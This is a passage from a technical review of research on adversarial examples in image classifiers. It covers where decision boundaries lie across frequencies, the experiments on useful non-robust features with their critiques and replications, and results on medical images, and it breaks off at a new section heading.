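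Larger subspaces tend to contain more of $w$, so a fair comparison uses subspaces of equal dimension. A short distance doesn't prove that the directions help the classifier. The tilted classifier with weights $(1, 10)$ had a boundary only 0.1 away along a coordinate of pure noise. A long distance may only mean that the search missed a closer boundary point, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distances with a version of DeepFool, which gives upper bounds.

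### A test with a known answer

The team first tried the method on artificial data. Each input had 100 dimensions, with one direction that separated two classes perfectly and 99 that held random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They trained a deep network and, for comparison, a logistic regression. The median distances were:

| Directions open to the attack | Deep network | Logistic regression |
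|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| 3 random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| 3 random directions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

(The printed definition puts the classes at 5 and −5, which would make the first row 5. They were probably at 2.5 and −2.5.)

The noise in a typical input has a length of about $\sqrt{99} \approx 10$, so an attacker restricted to noise usually has to add more noise than the input already contains. Even logistic regression responds to noise a little, because any finite training set contains chance correlations between the noise and the labels, but the deep network responds to noise more than necessary.

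The last row shows a weakness of the method. Three random directions contain a little of the separating direction, which is enough to cut the deep network's distance from 102 to 27.9 and make the contrast harder to see. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used random subspaces on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distances were all about the same. The method needs directions that roughly line up with the features, and for photographs nobody knows the features in advance.

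### Low and high frequencies

For photographs, the team used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns make up the broad light and dark areas, and high-frequency patterns make up fine detail. The team moved a block of 8 by 8 patterns (16 by 16 for ImageNet) from the lowest frequencies to the highest and, at each position, measured the distance to the boundary when only the patterns in the block could change. On CIFAR-10, with three colours, a block has 192 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the boundary's orientation were unrelated to frequency, every block would need a change about $\sqrt{3072/192} = 4$ times as long as an unrestricted one.

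For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to images along low-frequency directions and far along high-frequency ones, but for CIFAR-10 the distances were more even across frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 networks use features across the whole spectrum, including detail that people barely see. Because a randomly oriented boundary would also give even distances, they altered the training data to find out what caused the pattern.

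One experiment swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. The swap keeps all the information and all the distances between images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was now close at high frequencies and far at low ones, so the pattern comes largely from the data. The reversal was not exact, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.15% to 68.12% (with somewhat shorter training), so the network's architecture probably matters too.

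In another, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 patterns. A network trained on these images had a distant boundary at high frequencies. In the highest block, 95% of test images were more than 5 units away. Accuracy depended heavily on whether training and test images matched:

| DenseNet-121 trained on | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on filtered images |
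|---|---|---|
| original images | 93.03% | 27.45% |
| filtered images | 89.67% | 88.51% |

The 27.45% is the lowest of three results. Two other architectures trained on the original images scored 47% and 61% on the filtered ones. All three lost far more accuracy than the task required, since a DenseNet-121 trained without fine detail did almost as well as one trained with it.

High frequencies carry information about the class. Filtered images might confuse a standard network just because they look unfamiliar, but a network trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions correctly classified 57.29% of test images that contained only the highest frequencies, compared with 10% for guessing. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency versions alone, its accuracy on those test images fell to 10.01%, and the boundary had moved far away at high frequencies, although its earlier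 position there had done no harm. Another 30 epochs on both versions brought accuracy back to 59.11%.

A subspace can contain useful information even when the decision boundary is far away along it. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits make little use of high frequencies, but a network trained on digits with the low frequencies removed classified 98.71% of digits filtered this way correctly.

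### What adversarial training changes

The boundary was farther away overall in adversarially trained networks, and the increase was largest at high frequencies on all three datasets. The perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had hardly any high-frequency content, so the boundary moved most in directions where the perturbations had barely changed the training images.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with another artificial dataset. The two classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart along one direction and were separated by a small gap of size $\epsilon$ along a second. The network used the stripes and almost ignored the gap when $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, but switched abruptly to the gap when $\epsilon$ was above 0.5. A small shift of the training data along one direction can thus stop a network from relying on another direction.

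A simpler explanation for the lack of high-frequency perturbations may be that adversarial training keeps the network from relying on fine detail. PGD follows whichever directions raise the loss most, so if the network began to rely on fine detail, the next attack would exploit that and training would correct it.

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, used an attack that changes as few pixels as possible but can change each one a lot. For a CIFAR-10 network, changing a median of 13 of the 1,024 pixels (1.27%) was enough to change the network's answer. Adversarial training with the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit raised this only to 25 pixels (2.44%). In pictures of animals, the altered pixels were often around the head, and when the new answer was "deer" they tended to resemble antlers. Modas found these patterns in the animal pictures by looking at examples,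 so they are suggestive at most.

### Directions that belong to a class

Instead of choosing the directions in advance, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, derived them from the network. For each class $c$ they proceeded as follows:

1. Take images that the network assigns to other classes, and use DeepFool to bring each one to the boundary with $c$.
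2. At each boundary point, compute the matrix of second derivatives of $f_c - f_k$, where $k$ is the image's original class.
3. Average the matrices over all the images and find the eigenvectors of the result.

(In a ReLU network the exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the researchers estimated them from the change in the gradient over a small step.)

Large positive eigenvalues belong to directions in which the boundary bends towards the images. Jetley and colleagues predicted that moving an image far enough along such a direction would bring it into class $c$, that directions with large negative eigenvalues would take it out of the class, and that flat directions would have no effect. The class scores matched these predictions. Adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a "frog", and the pattern had much the same effect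 on other images. Subtracting it worked about as well. The researchers suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a contrast because a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it.

When they plotted the frog score against the amount of the pattern, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore approximately a sum,

$$f_c(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_\perp),$$

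where $s$ is the amount of the pattern in the image and $x_\perp$ is everything else. Adding an amount $t$ changes the score by $G(s+t) - G(s)$, whatever else the picture contains.

This explains why universal adversarial perturbations exist. These are single patterns that change a network's classification of a large share of images. Suppose the score for "frog" is 3 below the top score on an image of a deer and 5 below it on an image of a truck. A pattern that raises the frog score by 6 and leaves the other scores unchanged makes the network classify both images as frogs. This pattern is larger than the deer image alone would need, and universal perturbations are typically much larger than those made for a single image. The formula also explains why universal perturbations move most images into a few classes, which their inventors had noticed but not explained.

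Jetley and colleagues tested whether the network needs these directions by removing parts of the images before classification. When they kept only a small number of the most curved directions for each class, the network often still classified well, but it did much worse with the same number of flat directions. Perturbations from three different attacks also lay mostly in the curved directions. Accuracy on training and test images was nearly identical along the most curved directions, which is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis that adversarial examples for deep networks come from overfitting.

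Discarding vulnerable directions therefore costs accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network now changed 41.65% of its answers instead of all of them, but this rose to 88.3% when the perturbations were ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the length of the image. (Some of the 41.65% is probably due to the shrinking itself, because milder shrinking to 200 pixels gave a lower figure, 32.75%.)

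They concluded that suppressing these directions to gain robustness must reduce accuracy. This is true of a network that has finished training, but retraining can recover much of the loss. The DenseNet-121 above lost about 66 points of accuracy when the images were filtered only at test time, while one trained on filtered images scored only 4.5 points below the original accuracy.

### Errors on unmodified photographs

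A feature that predicts the label imperfectly should sometimes point to the wrong class, even if nobody has tampered with the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such errors among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
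| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The paper calls the 2,140 images (4.28% of the total) that only the robust network classified correctly the Jammed Set, and argues that non-robust features misled the standard network on them. Overall, the robust network classified 2,862 fewer images correctly than the standard network, so whatever adversarial training removed must have helped more often than it hurt.

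Zhang and colleagues then removed high frequencies from the images. The standard network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the Jammed Set but fell from 100% to 85.1% on the images that both networks had classified correctly. The filter corrected about 680 errors and introduced about 4,900.

To test causation, the researchers combined the high frequencies (fine detail) of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If fine detail were misleading by itself, the hybrid should often get the jammed image's wrong label. This happened in only 0.17% of random pairs. The researchers concluded that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the structure of its own image, a dependence they call spectral-spatial locking.

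### Does the selection produce the result?

The standard network's accuracy on the Jammed Set is 0% by construction, so changing the images cannot lower it. Suppose that no feature misleads either network, but that on 10% of all images each network is right half the time, independently of the other. The robust network alone will be right on a quarter of these, and they will form a Jammed Set containing 2.5% of all images. If filtering gives the standard network a new, independent 50% chance of being right on each image, its accuracy on the Jammed Set will rise from 0% to 50%. Its accuracy on the images that only it had classified correctly will fall from 100% to 50%.

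If cropping repeats the toss for both networks, it would also change most members of the Jammed Set but not its expected size. Zhang and colleagues found something similar. When they cropped 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 images left the set and 873 new ones entered. They call this the Substitution Paradox and see it as evidence that non-robustness moves from image to image, but the toss-up model produces it without any non-robust features.

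Real networks disagree this often by chance. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two standard ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. On 8.5% of ImageNet images, exactly one of the two was right. Their accuracies were almost equal, so each was the only one right on just over 4% of the images, about the same share as the Jammed Set. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) tested variants of a smaller network and found that 37.5% of ImageNet images were classified correctly by some variants and misclassified by others.

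The standard network's confidence also suggests that many of the jammed images were close calls. It averaged 52% on its wrong answers in the Jammed Set, compared with 66% on the images that only it classified correctly. Which images count as jammed depends heavily on the networks. When two Jammed Sets came from different architectures, the images they shared typically made up less than 15% of their union.

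The study's working definition of a jammed error is also too broad, because it includes any error that can be corrected by a change that preserves the image's meaning, such as a crop. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 on 324 zoomed and cropped versions of each image and counted a success if the model classified any of them correctly. Its accuracy rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, which means that about 87% of its errors were corrected. Random guessing would reach only 32.4% with 324 attempts. Some of the crops remove a distracting second object or enlarge a small one, so a successful correction doesn't show that a non-robust feature caused the error.

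The causal test doesn't resolve this. With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match the jammed image's wrong label 0.1% of the time, so 0.17% is close to no transfer. That result fits equally well with locking and with the fine detail never having pointed to the wrong class. As a check, Zhang and colleagues recombined the low and high frequencies of the same jammed image, but this restores the original image, and the network repeated its error in 99.9% of cases. A more useful check would transplant fine detail from correctly classified images and count how often the correct label transferred with it.

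A second standard network would provide the control that the study lacks. Researchers could select the images that one standard network misclassifies and another gets right, and apply the same filter. If the network that misclassified them recovered on about 32% of them, the recovery in the Jammed Set would not be evidence about robust training in particular. A much lower figure would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

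## Evidence that adversarial perturbations carry predictive features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn about ordinary photographs from adversarial perturbations made to fool a different network. They trained new networks on altered images and scored them on unaltered ones. The new networks could learn nothing about ordinary photographs from the perturbations if these only exploited faults in the original network. The researchers argue that networks are easy to fool because they respond to patterns that predict the class of both training images and new ones.

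### Useful and robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

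It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$.

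In the example from the report's first section, the measurement $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 and $x_2$ is always 0.1 or −0.1, both with the sign of the correct class. The features $x_1$ and $10x_2$ each have a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can make changes of length 0.2, the usefulness of $x_1$ falls to $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so it is robustly useful. The usefulness of $10x_2$ falls to $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$, so under attack it always indicates the wrong class.

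In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the sum. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, because the last layer combines them linearly. Standard training increases the correlation between this sum and the label, whether or not the features are robust.

### A training set with fewer non-robust features

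In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They built what they call a robustified training set:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the list of outputs of its second-to-last layer for image $x$.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its class.
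3. Change $x_0$ by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to make $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ small, where $x_r$ is the altered image.
4. Add $x_r$ to the new set with the label $y$.

The starting image has no connection with $y$, so its own features shouldn't predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should do so, provided that the descent leaves other features alone. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way from a standard network. They then trained new networks on both sets by standard training and tested them on ordinary test images:

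| Training method and data | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | Under attack, $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control images went through the same rebuilding process, so rebuilding the images did not cause the robustness. Each control image looks more like the random image it started from than the image whose label it carries, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set.

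The third network is only partly robust, and later tests were less favourable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. An adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy under attack, while one trained on robustified images had 2.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, which is stronger than plain PGD, and found robust accuracy of about 19% at the original $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and about 12% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Without random flips and crops of the training images, these figures fell to 8% and 4%.

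Li and colleagues call the original result a false sense of robustness, which is too harsh. At the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used, the stronger attack lowered the figure by only about 3 points. The $\ell_\infty$ limits are harder because a change of 4/255 to every colour value has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.87. The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that the same standard training gives a more robust network on some data than on other data, but not the idea that filtering the data can replace adversarial training.

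### Training on images with the wrong labels

The relabelled training sets are a more direct test of the claim. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a target class and used PGD to find a small change, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made a standard network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the changed image with the target class, so an image labelled "truck" might still look like an ordinary cat. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

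Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe two possible worlds in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics. In World 1, a network is sensitive to patterns that don't help it classify natural images, while in World 2 the patterns do help. The relabelled sets should give different results in the two worlds, as two classifiers from the section on tilted boundaries illustrate.

One classifier had weights $(1, 10)$, and its second coordinate was pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An attack of length 0.2 moves that coordinate by about 0.2 towards the target class. If the targets are random, the second coordinate then predicts the assigned label, so a new classifier trained on the adversarial examples learns to rely on it. On the original data, where the coordinate is noise, the new classifier is right about half the time. The other classifier worked on data with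 class means $\pm(1, 0.1)$, where the second coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly. A new classifier trained on its adversarial examples also learns to use the second coordinate, but is almost always right on the original data.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, every image received a random class. In the fixed-target set, all images of a class received the next class in the dataset's list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Accuracy on the original test images was as follows:

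| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give accuracies of 10% and about 11%. The training images all had labels that didn't match their visible content, except where a randomly chosen target happened to be the true class.

The fixed-target set gives the lower scores but is the stronger test. With random targets, an image's visible content barely predicts its label, so a network has little to learn except the perturbation. With fixed targets, visible content predicts the label perfectly, so a network could fit the whole training set without using the perturbations. It could learn to label cat images "deer", for example, but it would then get every cat in the test set wrong. A network that relied only on visible content would have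 test accuracy near zero, well below chance. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have relied heavily on the perturbations even though an easier-looking rule was available.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how often the network followed that other rule by shifting the test labels by one class too. The network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test images and the true label for 43.7%. About 40% of its answers matched neither.

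They also made a fixed-target set using an adversarially trained network instead of the standard one. A perturbation of length 0.5 rarely changes such a network's prediction, so these images should contain few non-robust features of the target class. The network trained on them scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, as expected if the perturbations carried no useful signal.

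The researchers reported accuracy at the end of training because their validation images also had false labels and couldn't reliably show when to stop. To check that the result didn't depend on one familiar test set, they also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. Accuracy there was 55% after training on random targets and 44% after training on fixed ones.

Other groups have reproduced the effect, though its size varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* confirmed that networks can learn from both sets. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on their own versions and got 46.8% accuracy with random targets and 21.9% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target figure is half that of Ilyas and colleagues but twice the accuracy of random guessing. On ImageNet-9, a reduced-size version of the same nine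 broad classes, Springer and colleagues got 49.2% with random targets and 38.3% with fixed targets.

### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

A network could learn from the random-target set without using any non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack can change it by only 0.1, so it is robust. Random labels make its correlation with the label zero, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned class, which raises the correlation to 0.1. A network may learn this weak correlation and apply it to natural images, where the feature is ten times as strong.

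With fixed targets, the correlation starts at −1 because every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat". The attack raises the correlation only to −0.9, so the feature is still associated with the wrong class, and a network that learns from it will do worse on natural images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier and used its ten outputs as features. Because they are linear, he could prove that they are robust to changes of $\ell_2$ length 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on only these ten features of the relabelled images. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed targets.

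Goh describes the 23.5% as "out of 88%", which seems to be a slip, because 87.9% is the Restricted ImageNet result and the matching CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. (He gives the 6.81% as "out of 44%", which does match CIFAR-10.) Guessing gives 10%, so robust features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing, or about a quarter, rather than the sixth or so that a total of 88% would imply. Goh calls his estimate a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might leak more.

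Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and say it was one reason for building the fixed-target set. Goh agrees that this set provides stronger evidence, because his features scored below chance on it. His test used only linear features, but Ilyas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a robust deep network. Accuracy was 25.2% with random targets, well above chance, and 5.8% with fixed targets. The argument for useful non-robust features should therefore rest on the fixed-target results.

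### Is the second network copying the first?

Wallace raised a different objection, that the false labels come from a trained network, so a new network that learns them may just be recovering what the first one learned. Distillation is the term for training one network on another's outputs.

The main experiment in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) uses no perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% test accuracy.

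Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network can copy the first one's choice of features but not its weights, since the relabelling experiments also work across architectures. They say this copying of features is their hypothesis. Copying the features would help only if they were useful on natural images. In Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment, the half-trained network might have labelled a horse "frog" because of a green background. Green backgrounds are more common in frog images, so the mistake contains useful information.

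This reply answers most of the objection. Wallace shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but the visible content of his images can explain those labels. In the fixed-target set, the visible content always points to the wrong class, so any useful information the second network gets must come through the perturbations.

A harder version of the objection is that a large enough collection of images, all labelled as the first network would label them, might determine its whole decision boundary, including the parts that depend on ears and tails. Wallace illustrates this with a small network that memorised 32 random points in the plane with random labels. He trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first, using the labels that the first network gave them. The second network classified 23 of the original points correctly, against 16 expected from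 guessing. Because the labels were random, the points had no real features to learn, so the second network had partly recovered the first one's boundary.

Engstrom and colleagues doubt that this happens with deep networks on photographs. About $d + 1$ suitable points determine a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but a deep network can fit far more points than its training set contains. They cite a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that the first network classifies in agreement with their labels, but that don't help a new network trained on them classify natural images. If agreement with the first network were enough, those examples should have helped too.

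### Why perturbations transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses these features for one network should often cause another to misclassify the input too. This would explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model did not explain. It would also explain why Tramèr and colleagues found attack directions that two networks shared.

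Ilyas and colleagues tested the link by training five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50 and measuring how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were also easier to fool. This held even when a transfer counted only if the network predicted the intended wrong class. However, five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures.

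Results from Springer and colleagues suggest that the features networks share aren't the most fragile ones. They made adversarial examples with a ResNet-50, using perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 2, and tested them on standard networks with other architectures. Targeted examples from a standard ResNet-50 hardly ever transferred. They transferred far more often when the ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained with a tiny limit of about 1/16, but untargeted examples improved only a little. Slight adversarial training presumably removes patterns that only one network uses and keeps those that several use.

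### What the features might be

The experiments establish that the perturbations contain something predictive without showing what it is. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for an answer in linear features, where the definitions reduce to a short formula. Let $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$. The worst change of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ runs along $a$, so the usefulness under attack is

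$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{s}.$$

The first term is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is the damage the attacker can do. The damage is large when the data vary little along $a$.

Goh applied this to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using the perpendicular axes of the data as features. High-frequency axes were less useful and less robust, and no single axis was both very useful and fragile. But he built features that were both by combining axes in two ways.

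One way to get a predictive feature that a small perturbation can reverse is to add up many weak signals. Suppose there are 100 measurements with independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the label because the noise partly averages out. A perturbation of length 0.01, spread evenly over all 100 measurements and directed against the label, reduces that correlation to zero, and a longer one in the same direction reverses it. Goh considers this kind of feature the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

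The other way is to contaminate a robust feature with noise. For example, the tilted classifier's score, $x_1 + 10x_2$, has a usefulness of 0.995, all of it from the first coordinate. For $\epsilon = 0.2$ the second term of the formula is 2.0, so under attack the usefulness falls to about −1. The score is therefore a useful non-robust feature by the formal definition, even though its fragile part, $x_2$, is pure noise.

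The definition therefore covers cases that most people would call a fault of the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues admit this but point out that their experiments are stricter than their definition. An attack on a contaminated feature reverses only the noise, so a new classifier trained with fixed targets would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on natural data. Goh agrees that the fixed-target experiment separates the two kinds of feature, and he considers it an open problem to find a definition that also separates them.

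### Small parts of recognisable things

Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things that people recognise. A faint perturbation can't easily change the shape of a whole dog, but it can easily change the fine texture of the dog's nose, which predicts "dog" almost as well. They describe these small patterns as entangled with the larger ones, and distinguish them from artefacts, which predict the label but are unrelated to the visible object.

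To look for entanglement, they took the networks trained on relabelled images, which should rely on non-robust features, and tested them on robustified test images, in which only robust features should be useful. If the non-robust features were all artefacts, the networks trained on random targets should do no better than guessing, and those trained on fixed targets should do worse. The ranges below cover four robustified test sets, built with robust networks trained at $\ell_2$ limits from 1/16 to 1:

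| Training set | Robustified CIFAR-10 | Robustified ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed targets | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11.1% |

The random-target results on CIFAR-10 are no higher than the 23.5% that Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone, so they are weak evidence about entanglement. Leakage doesn't explain the fixed-target results, which are barely above chance on CIFAR-10 but about twice chance on ImageNet-9. The ImageNet-9 result is the best evidence in the study.

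Even that evidence depends on the test images having no non-robust features, and they probably have some. If they had none, networks trained on robustified images should be much harder to fool than Li and colleagues found. Some small predictive patterns may have survived in the test images, where the networks could detect them directly.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a perturbation for one network looks like static, but the average of perturbations for several networks can show a recognisable shape, such as the outline of a frog. The researchers used pixel-level annotations to isolate the recognisable parts. These parts fooled networks more effectively than the rest, although they covered less of the image and had a smaller norm. This is consistent with entanglement and with Shamir and colleagues' finding that the on-manifold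 part of a perturbation can resemble the target class.

### Usefulness outside supervised learning

All these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels. They compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

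For each method, Li and colleagues trained a network on the robustified set or on the control set that Ilyas and colleagues' procedure builds from a standard network. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs, using the labels of the same set, and tested it on natural images. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with natural training images. A feature's final score is the worst of the four ratios:

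| Features in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each non-robust image is a random photograph plus a change of at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ length, and its label depends on the change. A self-supervised network is trained without labels, so it is likely to represent the photograph, which makes up nearly all of the image, and unlikely to preserve the faint pattern added to it. The robustified images had no length limit, so their visible content can match their labels, and the comparison therefore doesn't separate how useful a pattern is from how large it is.

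A further experiment avoids part of this problem by starting from random noise instead of photographs. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning and tested whether four training methods could learn from them on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy, supervised learning 18.7%, diffusion 13.7% and masked image modelling 10.1%, where guessing gives 10%. Features extracted from diffusion and masked image modelling also worked best with the method that had produced them, though less well than the contrastive features did. However, images made from noise don't resemble natural ones, and in Ilyas and colleagues' control, starting from noise reduced accuracy from 87.68% to 45.60%.

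Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when both methods used a ResNet-50. But attacks that didn't target the supervised loss could still reduce classification accuracy. A contrastive network with a linear classifier on top was 78.5% accurate without an attack and 70.3% accurate when the attack maximised the full contrastive loss. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's outputs for the altered image away from those for the original, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. An attack on the supervised loss lowered it to less than 1%.

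These findings limit how much of transfer shared non-robust features can explain, since networks share those features mainly when they learn in similar ways. They don't contradict the fixed-target result. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on natural data, and a pattern can meet that definition even if networks learn it only through supervised training. Li and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a feature to help with several tasks. The title of their paper is defensible by that standard, but the perturbations still carry information about the class.

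### Biomedical images

In April 2026, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, using five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection. They perturbed every training image that a standard network classified correctly, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, and trained a new network of the same architecture on the relabelled results. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some classes are much larger than others.

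The new networks did far better than guessing on all five sets. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST (tissue samples), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), where guessing gives 50%. The study has no fixed-target set for all five tasks, so leaked robust features may explain part of these scores. But PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes. If the attack always targeted the class an image didn't belong to, the relabelled X-rays were in effect a fixed-target set, and the 81.62% would be strong evidence that the perturbations carry predictive features.

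Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, to see how much accuracy is lost when a network relies mainly on robust features. They then tested the standard and robust networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other corruptions. For PathMNIST and OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the balanced accuracies were:

| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary test images | 88.55% | 76.08% |
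| PathMNIST, corrupted images | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary test images | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted images | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points but improved accuracy on corrupted images in all but PneumoniaMNIST. The features that adversarial training suppresses therefore seem to help when new images come from the same source and to fail when image quality changes. Part of the gap on corrupted images may instead arise because Mouton and colleagues didn't train the standard networks on blurred or noisy images. Doing so might have made those networks less sensitive to such changes.

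## Adversarial examples that come from the model, not the data

The fixed-target experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations, but not necessarily all, carry features that predict the class of natural images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for another network to learn.

### An attack that fools only one network

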